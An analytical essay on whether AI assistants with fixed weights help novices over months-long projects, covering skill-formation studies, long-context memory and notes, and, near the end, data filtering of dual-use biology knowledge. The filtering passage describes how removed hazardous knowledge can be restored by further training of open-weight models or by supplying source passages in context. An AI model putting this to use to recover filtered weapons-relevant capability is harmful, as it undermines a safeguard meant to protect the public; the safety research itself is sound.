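People can get better results with a model without getting better at the work themselves, as the novices in the computer study may have done. The reply to the argument from fixed weights depends on a person improving from one attempt to the next, so better results alone aren't enough to support it. Researchers in other fields have tested for such improvement by giving people an assistant, taking it away and seeing how they do alone.

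*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a repeated finding from these experiments: assistance can raise people's performance while they have it but leave their unaided ability the same or lower. The outcome varies a good deal with the assistant's design.

### Practice problems and exams

In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school took part in an experiment on learning mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, they came from about fifty classes and had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's work. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared three ways of doing the practice problems. One group had only their textbooks and notes, a second also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a version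 that drew on teachers' advice and gave hints instead of answers.

All the pupils then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems, and their test scores matched those of pupils who practised without AI.

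Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The hints prevented most of the harm. Practice scores more than doubled with them, but the pupils don't seem to have learned anything extra, so success with an assistant is evidently a poor guide to what someone has learned.

In a Harvard trial the same autumn, however, students learned more from an AI tutor than in class, and in less time. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a physics tutor built on established teaching principles and tested with 194 undergraduates over two weeks. Each student studied one topic with the tutor and another in a class where experienced instructors had students work through problems. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) adds that the advantage applies to a first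 introduction to difficult material. The trial covered only two topics and did not compare the tutor with an ordinary chatbot or a textbook.

Even showing people worked solutions can help them learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people. Those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received none. The people without help may have learned little because they got stuck.

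### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied adults learning something for work. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with it. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the complete answer if asked. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

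The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. If the assistant made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. They weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But all of them finished both programs, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

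Screen recordings of the people with the assistant showed six ways of using it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
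| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find faults or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods. Those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with, and those who kept asking about faults may have been struggling anyway. Still, the two people who had the assistant write code and then asked about it did far better than the four who had it write everything and asked nothing.

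The bottom row of the table is awkward for the reply because it closely resembles the potter's cycle of making a bowl, reporting the crack and trying whatever the model suggests. The four programmers in that row asked the assistant to solve their problems and seldom asked it to help them understand what had gone wrong. A potter who writes "how do I stop this crack?" every evening could end up in the same position. One who also asks why the crack ran across the base, and guesses before reading the model's answer, would probably learn more.

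### Answers and feedback

Most of these results are explained by whether people still make the effort that learning takes. People learn a skill by trying something, finding that it doesn't work, and working out what to change. If a fixed model gives them the answer first, they get the work done but miss that practice. If the same model instead comments on an attempt they have already made, they still get the practice and may also find out about a mistake they couldn't have spotted.

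People tend to take the answer when it is easy to get. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping people away from AI. In an early trial run, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and in a second run about 25% still did despite explicit warnings.

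Skilled people may be better at getting help from AI without losing practice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, and looks for a pattern in their practice records that suggests reliance on AI. A stronger pattern was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among people linked to the teams for two elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of those contests, those who had moved furthest towards the pattern tended to do better without AI. This evidence is observational, and people who qualify for elite contests differ from everyone else in many ways, but it fits Moulange's view of who gains most from models.

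Shen and Tamkin cite earlier research with mixed results on who benefits from AI. In call centres, consulting and writing, less skilled workers tended to gain most. But when small-business owners in Kenya got advice from GPT-4, the stronger businesses improved and the weaker ones did worse. This may be because a call-centre worker can pass on a good reply more or less unchanged, whereas a shopkeeper, much like a laboratory novice, has to judge the advice and then carry it out.

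### Learning with the hands

Mathematics and programming involve almost no manual skill. The nearest evidence on that comes from surgery, where students practise on simulators:

- In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, 70 medical students learned a simulated operation. Those with an AI tutor performed better than those whom an expert taught remotely, and better than those who got no feedback.
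- In *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, 97 trainees practised removing a simulated tumour five times and then did a realistic operation. Trainees who got AI feedback as they worked had the highest overall scores. Experts who didn't know how each person had trained rated them about the same as trainees with an instructor in the room (4.30 against 4.11).
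- In a trial of 124 students that *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews, an AI tutor and a human tutor did about equally well.

*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pools four small studies and finds, with low certainty, a slight advantage for AI in expert-rated skill. So software can teach beginners a manual skill about as well as a person can, at least over an hour or two. This counts against the strongest form of the tacit knowledge objection, that such skills can pass only from one person to another.

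But a surgical simulator bases its feedback on measurements of what the student's hands are doing. A potter who sends a chatbot a photograph of a finished bowl gives it much less information. Live video of the potter at the wheel would come closer to the simulator's measurements. Nobody seems to have run a trial like these on laboratory skills.

### Skills that people already have

Relying on an assistant might also erode skills people already have. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for growths called adenomas, some of which turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined the records of four Polish centres that began using AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years'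 experience. In the three months before AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI.

The AI may not have caused the fall. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have had less time for each patient. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study lacks data on how long the doctors spent looking, which could greatly affect how much they found.

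Another reason for doubt is that when the doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. AI usually raises the detection rate, so something else seems to have changed, such as the patients or the pace of work. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

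A longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It compared 4,712 examinations over three years at a centre that had put AI in half its rooms. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving even when they worked without AI, and the weaker ones stayed the same. This study wasn't randomised either. The two studies leave it unclear whether experienced people lose a skill through AI use, and neither included beginners.

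### A person who only wants the result

We can only infer how these findings apply to laboratory work, because none of the participants was working at a laboratory bench and most of the experiments lasted hours, while a weapon project would take months. The aims also differ. A school wants pupils who can do mathematics without help, but someone who wants a weapon may not care what they learn as long as they get the weapon.

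Someone who can keep using the model never has to work without it, so the Turkish pupils' practice scores, which rose a great deal, are a better guide to how that person would do than their test scores. The potter doesn't need to memorise a firing temperature that the model can supply at any time. If the company blocked the potter's account, this dependence would become a weakness, and the potter might even be worse off than someone who had learned from books.

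Even with the model available, though, somebody has to catch its mistakes. Suppose a bowl depends on ten decisions that the potter takes from the model, and any wrong one ruins it. The model gets each decision right with probability *r*, and the potter notices and corrects a share *k* of its mistakes. The chance that all ten decisions are right is

(*r* + (1 − *r*)*k*)¹⁰.

With invented numbers, this gives:

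| | Potter catches no mistakes | Potter catches half |
|---|---|---|
| Model right 90% of the time | 35% | 60% |
| Model right 99% of the time | 90% | 95% |

Knowing something about clay helps a potter a lot with the weaker model but hardly at all with the stronger one. So as models improve, people lose less by failing to learn what the model knows. The calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated and that the potter can carry out every decision, which no beginner can do.

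Manual work is different from programming because the potter can't hand it over to a chatbot. Programmers who had the assistant write everything met few errors, because the code it gave them worked. The potter still has to centre the clay after getting good advice about centring, and so keeps practising by hand however much they rely on the model.

Diagnosis is easier to hand over, and a potter who photographs every crack and follows every suggestion could become good at centring in six months without learning to diagnose a crack. That would also limit how much the model could help, because a potter who never learns what matters about a crack will send much the same message at the end of the six months as at the beginning. Asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't change that, which may partly explain why the heaviest users in the laboratory trial were no more likely to succeed at growing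 cells.

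## How well notes, long contexts and assistant memory carry a months-long project

A potter who leaves every diagnosis to a model learns little about cracks, but the bowls might still improve if the assistant kept track of the project. In July the model would need to know which clay the potter bought in March, which changes failed, and why the potter gave up on thick bases. None of this is in the model's weights, so it has to be in the context window as text or pictures. The four main ways to put it there are keeping the whole conversation, summarising it, saving notes in a file, and having software fetch pieces of old conversations.

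### The size of a project's record

The Active Site trial gives some idea of how much text a novice and a model produce together. Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over the 39 sessions, and the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens. It isn't clear what that total includes, because *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* refers to tokens people consumed in its main text but tokens they generated in a chart caption.

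The difference could be large, because chat software sends the whole conversation again with every message. Suppose the potter has 23 exchanges in one conversation, with 600 tokens of question and answer in each. The transcript is 13,800 tokens long. But the model handles 600 tokens in the first exchange, 1,200 in the second and so on, which adds up to

600 × (1 + 2 + … + 23) = 165,600 tokens,

or 12 times the length of the transcript. If the researchers counted in this way, the heaviest user's conversations may have come to only about 120,000 tokens. If they counted each message once, the conversations came to 1.4 million. They counted prompts by running a script over the chat records, and probably counted tokens from the same records, so the larger figure seems likelier. It is also the harder case for an assistant's memory.

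The table compares some possible records with a context window of a million tokens. It uses 400 tokens per page, which matches Anthropic's estimate that 200,000 tokens are about 500 pages. The average of 600 tokens per exchange is a guess, but since nobody used more than 1.4 million tokens in total, the true average can't be much above 1,500.

| Record | Tokens | Share of the window |
|---|---|---|
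| A log of sixty bowls, half a page each | 12,000 | 1% |
| A page of notes a day for six months | 73,000 | 7% |
| An average participant's 900 exchanges | 540,000 | 54% |
| The heaviest user's exchanges over eight weeks | 1.4 million | 140% |
| The heaviest user's pace, kept up full-time for six months | 9.3 million | 930% |

Six months of deliberately written notes fit easily in the context window, but a transcript of everything may not. Photographs also take up room, and with a limit of 600 per request, the potter could include ten of each bowl.

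### Keeping the whole conversation

According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, the company's newest models all have a context window of a million tokens in ordinary chat. Several older models still on offer have 500,000, and the rest have 200,000.

Keeping the full transcript means nobody has to decide beforehand what matters. Suppose the potter mentions in February that the garage window lets in a draught, and in May the bowls start to crack on one side. The potter may have forgotten the remark and would never have put it in a log, but it is still in the transcript, where the model can connect it with the cracks. Collins's laser builders left out important details because they didn't know those details mattered, and a complete record gives some protection against that.

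But a model may not use a sentence even when it is in the context window. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on memory in language models, says they have perfect recall of the 300 or so pages that fit in a 128,000-token window. Anthropic, however, says its own models lose accuracy in long contexts, which it calls context rot, though it gives no figures. The essay also reports that GPT-4 failed at somewhere between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens on BABILong, a test in which a model must combine facts scattered through a very long text.

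GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models surely do better. But a diagnosis often requires combining scattered facts, which is harder than finding a single sentence. A thick base, a damp week and a new bag of clay might together have caused the potter's crack, with each mentioned in a different month.

Long contexts also cost money. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a developer price of $10 per million input tokens, so asking one question with a full window costs about $10. Text stored from a recent request costs only 25 cents per million tokens. Sending the six months of daily notes would cost 73 cents at the full price. Subscribers pay a flat fee instead, but Anthropic says conversations long enough to need summarising use up more of their allowance.

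### Summaries that leave out the reason

When a conversation has nearly filled the context window, the software can have the model summarise the older part and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. Anthropic does this automatically for paying users who have switched on a feature that lets Claude run code, and says that most conversations can then go on indefinitely. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes programs that summarise hours of work in a few thousand tokens while trying to preserve the main decisions, changes to files and unfinished tasks.

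The reasons for the decisions are easier to lose, which is why Claude Code undid Patel's improvements. According to his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), the program made a new summary about every half-hour at the time. His account doesn't show how often the reasons were lost, but such losses are unsurprising.

Suppose that in March the potter starts drying bowls for ten days because those dried for four days had cracked. The summary includes only "dry for ten days", without the reason. In June the potter asks how to finish a batch sooner, and the model suggests cutting the drying time to four days. The suggestion is sensible based on the summary alone, but following it would bring the cracks back.

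Losses also build up, since each new summary covers the previous one as well as the latest messages. If a reason has a 90% chance of surviving each summary, its chance of surviving *n* of them is 0.9ⁿ. At the heaviest user's pace, six months in one conversation would need about nine summaries with a window of a million tokens, which gives the reason a 39% chance of surviving. With a window of 200,000 tokens, it would need about 46 summaries, and the chance would be below 1%. The 90% is invented, and a good summary might keep an important reason almost every time. But a larger window helps even when the whole project doesn't fit in it, because the conversation needs fewer summaries.

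A customer quoted in Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* makes much the same point, praising the larger window because their company no longer has to compact repeatedly and lose the nuances of complicated systems. Anthropic chose the testimonial to promote the product, so it isn't a measurement, but it suggests that compaction had been losing details the customer wanted.

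A lost reason may be recoverable, because Anthropic keeps the full chat history and Claude can go back to it after making a summary. But something has to prompt the search. Claude can look for the answer if the potter asks "why did we decide on ten days?", but if the potter asks only how to work faster, nothing in the question or the summary indicates that there is anything to look for.

Some of the reasons behind a model's answers are lost before any summary is written. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. With older Claude models, Anthropic's software for developers removes that reasoning from earlier turns. With most newer Claude models, it keeps the reasoning by default.

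### Notes that the model can read and write

A notes file avoids repeated summarising because its wording stays the same until somebody changes it. The software puts the file into the context window at the start of each session, and the model may be able to add to it. If the file contains "dry for ten days, because bowls dried for four days cracked", the reason will still be there in July. The potter can also read and correct the file, which is much harder with a million tokens of conversation.

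*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares such files to the diaries and whiteboards that people with amnesia rely on. The files let the model start from where the project stands, though they don't make it better at reading or reasoning. Anthropic advises developers of AI agents that work over many sessions to design the saved material so that a new session can resume the work quickly.

When the notes outgrow the model's context window, or fill so much of it that accuracy suffers, the software has to select which parts to load. Claude's "projects" feature, which keeps a user's related documents and chats together, searches the stored material and loads the parts that seem relevant. If a potter asks about cracked rims and the important page mentions only the garage window, the search may miss that page, and the model will then answer without it.

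Notes can also preserve mistakes. Suppose a bowl cracks because its base is too thick, and the clumsy potter tries a thinner base but makes it badly. The next bowl cracks too, so the potter writes "not the base thickness" in the file, and the model reads this false conclusion in every later conversation. Without the file, the model might suggest a thinner base again, and this time the potter might manage it. Forgetting can therefore save the project when the potter's conclusion was wrong, although it wastes a bowl when the conclusion was right. A better note would say "thinner base tried once, walls uneven, cracked", so that the model could still suggest another attempt.

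### Memory of past conversations

Assistant memory takes less work for the user, because the software decides what to save and when to use it. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that ChatGPT keeps details the user has explicitly asked it to remember and can also draw on past chats. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail of those chats, and recommends saving anything it should always remember.

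Claude used to summarise conversations after they ended, but now adds to its memory while the user is chatting, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Cowork, a product that carries out office tasks, uses the same memory. Claude can also search old chats if the user asks it to continue where they left off.

According to Anthropic, a search from inside a project covers only that project's conversations, while a search from outside covers only chats that belong to no project. A potter who discussed cracks in ordinary chats in January and then set up a project in April could not find the January chats from inside it. This is a sensible way to keep unrelated work apart, but it could surprise someone who assumes the assistant remembers everything.

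The companies seem to have designed these features for short facts that stay true for months. OpenAI's examples are a user's name, favourite colour and liking for Thai food, and Anthropic's is how a manager likes her updates written. The potter's project produces facts that change every week, and the model may need an old one only to understand why a newer one replaced it.

The software can have trouble keeping up with facts that change because it may store them in several places. OpenAI says ChatGPT may find information about a user in the memory summary, saved memories, past chats, uploaded files and connected apps. If the potter changes clay and tells the assistant, an older file could still name the old clay.

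Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's figures for how well ChatGPT's memory works. Between 2025 and 2026, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to users' preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%. OpenAI credits the gains to a new version of "dreaming", a background process that picks out useful information from a user's chat history.

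These are large improvements in a year, though the company measured them itself. If we treat 82.8% as the chance of recalling any one fact, independently of the others, the chance of recalling all three facts needed for a diagnosis is 0.828³, or 57%. In 2025 it would have been 31%. A potter who relied on assistant memory alone would still often get advice based on only some of the relevant facts.

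### What memory benchmarks measure

Researchers have built many tests of memory across conversations. LongMemEval, from 2024 and still in use, tests how well a chat assistant recalls what a user told it in earlier sessions. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) tests a new memory method on LongMemEval and on PersonaMem, which has 589 questions about particular users. It compares the method with seven others, five of which build an organised memory from past conversations and two of which search for relevant information without building one.

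PersonaMem's material averages 26,000 tokens, and *Beyond Memory Construction* calls its sessions substantially longer. Yet the heaviest user in the laboratory trial may have produced more than fifty times as much, and even the guess for an average participant is about twenty times as much. A system could do well on PersonaMem and still be unable to keep track of a project that size. BEAM, cited in *AgentMemBench* (2026), comes closer; its paper is titled *Beyond a million tokens*.

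Some newer benchmarks also test whether a system can stop using outdated information. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, in which a good answer combines details from several sessions and avoids anything that a later session has overturned. This test is closer to the potter's situation, where "use the grey clay" may be right in April and wrong in June. The benchmark compares models that read the whole history with six systems that store and retrieve memories. *MemOps* (2026), another benchmark for long conversations, cites two tests of conversations with several participants. Those tests would matter more for a workshop than for someone working alone.

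The results of such tests depend on the model as well as the memory system. *From Recall to Forgetting* used GPT-4o-mini to write the answers for all six memory systems, and *Beyond Memory Construction* used GPT-5-mini. Using the same model within each test makes the comparison fair, but both are small, older models, and a stronger one might make better use of the same notes.

The potter also needs more than answers about the past. A model could correctly recall what happened to bowl 31 and still suggest the wrong change for bowl 32. The agents in *LabBench* made this kind of mistake even with the evidence in front of them, so better memory wouldn't have fixed it.

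### Writing experience into the weights

All four mechanisms leave the model's weights unchanged. Some researchers want a model to store what it reads in its weights, so that it wouldn't have to keep rereading the same notes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two designs from Google researchers.

The earlier one, Titans, adds a small network that serves as a memory. As text comes in, the program measures how well this network already predicts certain associations in it. When the prediction is poor, the program adjusts the network's weights slightly to store the new association, and it lets old ones fade. The model can later query the memory network and use the result along with the text in its context window. After further training on BABILong, Titans was right more than 90% of the time with a million tokens of text. But the largest version had only 760 million weights,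 far fewer than a mid-sized model.

The later design, Hope, goes further by letting different parts of the model change at different speeds. Fast parts pick up new material, and slower ones retain lasting knowledge. In one experiment, researchers gave models material on two languages with few speakers, one after the other. Models that relied on ordinary in-context learning lost their grasp of the first language after receiving material on the second. Those with three levels of memory did nearly as well on the first language as if they had never seen the second.

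Neither design seems likely to reach a lone potter soon. Companies keep costs down by running many users' requests together through the same weights, which they can't do if each user has different weights. According to the essay, early uses will probably be updates shared by many users, or versions that large firms pay to have trained on their own documents.

A simpler method is ordinary fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning (training by reward). In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt thought this would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that an AI could perhaps run the process itself. No company had turned this into an easy feature. It would also need many examples, and sixty bowls may be too few.

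Even a model that learned by updating its weights could learn only from what reached its context window. If the potter never notices that the left hand presses harder than the right, the potter won't mention it, and the model can't store it.

### Four things a project has to remember

How much any of this matters depends on what the project needs to carry forward. The table divides this into four kinds.

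| What the project must remember | Example from pottery | How well text preserves it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and past failures | Bowl 31 had a thick base, dried for four days and cracked | Very well, once somebody writes it down |
| Reasons for decisions | Why the bowls now dry for ten days | Well in full notes, badly in short summaries |
| New concepts | An idea that is in no book and takes weeks to grasp | Researchers disagree |
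| The feel of the work | How hard to press when centring | Hardly at all |

A list of past failures takes little space and can be worth a great deal. In the ten-causes example, a potter who took the model's first suggestion, which was right half the time, had a 67% chance of success within four bowls. If the potter lists the failures each time, and every new suggestion also has an even chance of being right, the chance of success rises to

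1 − (½)⁴ = 94%.

The list never has more than three entries, adds as many percentage points as the model's first suggestion did, and requires no memory from the model. Assuming an even chance for later suggestions is optimistic, since a model that was wrong twice may not understand the problem. Still, a few lines of text can provide much of the benefit of a continuous memory.

Writing down the reason for a rule takes only a little longer than writing the rule alone, but people often leave the reason out because it seems obvious at the time. A potter who has just thrown away six cracked bowls doesn't need a note to explain the ten-day rule, but by June the memory has faded and only the rule remains. People forget reasons much as summaries omit them, and if both happen, nobody can recover the reason.

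New concepts are the hard case. Byrnes thinks that no text could give a fixed model a body of ideas that its weights lack. But few of a potter's new ideas are of this sort. The potter might call part of the garage the "thirsty corner" because dry air there pulls water out of one side of a bowl. The name is new, but it can be explained in one sentence using only ideas the model already has. Someone working from established science would mostly need concepts like this one.

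In the experiment with the two languages, the models learned something of a language from text alone, which suggests that a context window can convey a fairly large body of new material. But the second language displaced the first, so earlier material may be lost as a project adds more. The models were small by current standards and could rely on their general knowledge of grammar, so the experiment doesn't settle whether Byrnes is right.

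The feel of the work stays with the person who uses it, so losing it from the record matters less than one might expect. A potter needs to know how hard to press, but the model can advise from a note that the potter has trouble centring the clay. The loss matters more if the potter stops for several months or if somebody else takes over the project from the notes.

### Briefing the model afresh

A person can therefore restore much of what a model loses between conversations. The potter opens a new chat, pastes in the log and asks the next question. A new human adviser would need hours to read six months of notes, but the model can read them quickly and as often as the potter likes. The potter's main task is keeping the log, which a careful potter would do anyway.

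The briefing can't supply a second opinion formed over time. A teacher who had watched the potter for six months might know that the potter always underestimates how damp a bowl is, or blames the clay for problems caused by rushing. These habits won't be in the log because the potter isn't aware of them. The log also reflects what its writer believes. Someone convinced that the clay is at fault will record each new bag but forget to record the weather, so a model that reads the log is likely to focus on the clay too.

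The full conversations would help here, since they contain remarks that the potter never thought of as evidence. A model that read them all might notice that every cracked bowl came after a busy weekend. A short log is easier to search and use accurately, but it contains only what the potter chose to record. The potter could keep both and use the conversations when the log lacked the answer.

Starting a new conversation without a briefing can also be useful. The model won't know the potter's theories about the crack, so it may question an explanation the potter has already accepted. A human teacher who has spent months on the same problem can't easily do that.

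In a well-documented field, the model's lack of lasting memory is probably more a nuisance than a barrier, as long as the person keeps good records. For someone who keeps poor records, it could be a serious handicap, and assistant memory would only partly make up for it. A trial could test this by giving two groups the same model for several months and switching off its memory for one of them. The Active Site trial compared using models with using the internet alone, so it doesn't show how much better memory would have helped.

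Participants in the trial could use several companies' models at once. OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of the tokens, Google's for 32.6% and Anthropic's for 25.7%. If the typical participant divided their questions in this way, each company's memory feature could have held only part of the project's record. Only the participants' own memories and the laboratory notebooks they kept could have held all of it.

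### When a new model replaces the old one

The adviser may also change during a long project. In the trial described in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, participants received GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. They had 12 sessions with GPT-5 and five with Claude Opus 4.1, too few to show how better models would have affected people who had them from the start.

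Model changes could matter more in a longer project. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic went from Fable 5 to 5.1 and then 5.2. A potter who started in June and always took the newest version would have had three advisers by the end of the year. None of them would have learned from the potter's bowls, but the third might give better advice about them than the first.

If a project fails in March because the model keeps giving a wrong answer, the person can ask again in September, when a different model may get it right. The argument from fixed weights doesn't account for this kind of improvement. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled the trial's participants. Someone who had kept a record of the failed attempts could return to them with the newer model instead of starting again.

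Notes make it easier to switch models because any model can read them. Memory features also store text outside the weights, so a new model from the same company can use what the software saved under the old one. A user who moves to another company's assistant has to take the notes along.

Some of what the person has learned about the old model will be less useful with the new one. Over several months the potter may have found that the old model is reliable about glazes but not drying times, and that it gives better answers when asked for three possible causes instead of one. The new model may have different weaknesses, and a potter who still relies on its advice about glazes could lose several bowls before discovering them.

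## What fixed weights still offer for safety

A new release can change which advice the potter should trust, but the weights stay the same between releases. This also helps safety testers, because the weights they examine before release are the ones the public will use. If the developer leaves a hazardous subject out of the training text, the model won't learn it later from users. So even someone who accepts that the human does the learning can argue that fixed weights make the model's contribution easier to measure and limit.

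### Leaving a subject out of training

Most safeguards apply to a model that has already learned the hazardous material. The developer trains it to refuse certain requests or adds software that checks questions and answers, but the knowledge stays in the weights. Data filtering removes the material before training, so the model doesn't learn it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this on language models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch. Their software searched the training text for terms common in writing about dual-use biology, meaning research that could help either medicine or weapons. The stricter filter dropped every document containing two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a final phase that used more specialised text. A milder version rechecked some of the final-phase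 documents and restored those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

The researchers then tested the models on harmless biology questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. In the original set, always choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, where the models had to judge each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

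The removal also held up fairly well when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on unrelated text, which companies often do, did not restore the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much training for someone who already has the skill and equipment to retrain a model, though good training material may be hard to assemble. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that filtering was less durable in specialised biology models. They left viral proteins out of the training data, but modest further training on those proteins restored nearly all the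 lost performance. This weakness mainly concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Someone who only chats with a model on a company's website cannot retrain it, so fixed weights offer a stronger defence there.

Filtering may work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge as a harmless test case by filtering individual words and phrases out of the training data. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The largest model had only 1.8 billion weights, so we can't be sure that the trend continues up to the size of the models people now use.

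A strict filter also removes useful knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) measures the loss in neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, in equivalent training compute. The loss was 67% with a strict filter and 7% with a weak one. A developer who wants a model to help with vaccines therefore has a reason to filter lightly. According to an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, a model may also use the harmless material that remains to work out some of what was removed.

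Several companies said in 2025 that they filtered their training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none said precisely what they removed or how well it worked. Anthropic still judges that its best models, whatever it filters out, could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. So data filtering is better evidence of how safe a fixed model could be than of how safe today's models are.

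### What a person can put back

Filtering keeps a subject out of the weights θ, but a person can still put it into the context *c*. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract containing the answer. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's handling of a subject after training, made it harder for models to use the abstracts. The researchers therefore recommend combining it with filtering.

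This finding weakens the case for filtering less than it may seem to. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage can usually read it too, so the model adds little. They also wrote the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them given the abstract. The test therefore shows that a model can pick a fact out of a passage, not that it can master a field missing from its training data. Byrnes's thought experiment about linear algebra concerned a whole field, and if he is right, removing an entire field would do more lasting good than removing scattered facts.

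The person also has to find the passage and recognise that it matters. Suppose a developer removes everything about glazes from a model's training text, and the potter's glaze then develops fine cracks. One page in the library explains that the glaze shrinks more than the clay as it cools. A master would know where to look, but a beginner who looks up "cracked bowl" will probably find a chapter on drying.

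The table gives each potter an invented chance of finding the page. A beginner who finds it understands it half the time, a potter with some training 60% of the time, and a master 90% of the time. Both models give a correct explanation 90% of the time, but the filtered one needs the page to do so.

| Potter | Finds the page | Solves it from the page alone | Solves it with the page and a filtered model | Solves it with an unfiltered model |
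|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 20% | 10% | 18% | 90% |
| Some training | 50% | 30% | 45% | 90% |
| Master | 80% | 72% | 72% | 90% |

Filtering hurts the beginner most, lowering their chance of finding a solution from 90% to 18%. The filtered model still helps a little. It helps the potter with some training most, because the beginner seldom finds the page and the master doesn't need it explained.

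Time works against the filter. If the beginner searched once a month, with a fresh 20% chance each time, the chance of having found the page after six months would be

1 − 0.8⁶ = 74%.

The page could then go into the project's notes and be available in every later conversation. This is probably too generous to the beginner, who may fail each month for the same reason, by searching under "drying". But the potter also learns from the bowls, and the search becomes much easier once it is clear that the cracks are only in the glaze. The filtered model may help with that too, since it still has general information about materials that shrink as they cool.

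However, a filtered model may give a wrong answer instead of a warning that it lacks the information. Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave far fewer correct answers to medical questions than the unfiltered ones. A beginner who doesn't know that the developer filtered out material on glazes has no reason to distrust the model's advice about them, and could waste several months on it, which would make the filtered model worse than no model at all.

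### How continual learning would weaken both benefits

Developers currently test a model and add safeguards after training it, so safety work comes last. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* by Rohan Subramani, Rauno Arike and others calls this a "last-mover advantage" and argues that continual learning would end it.

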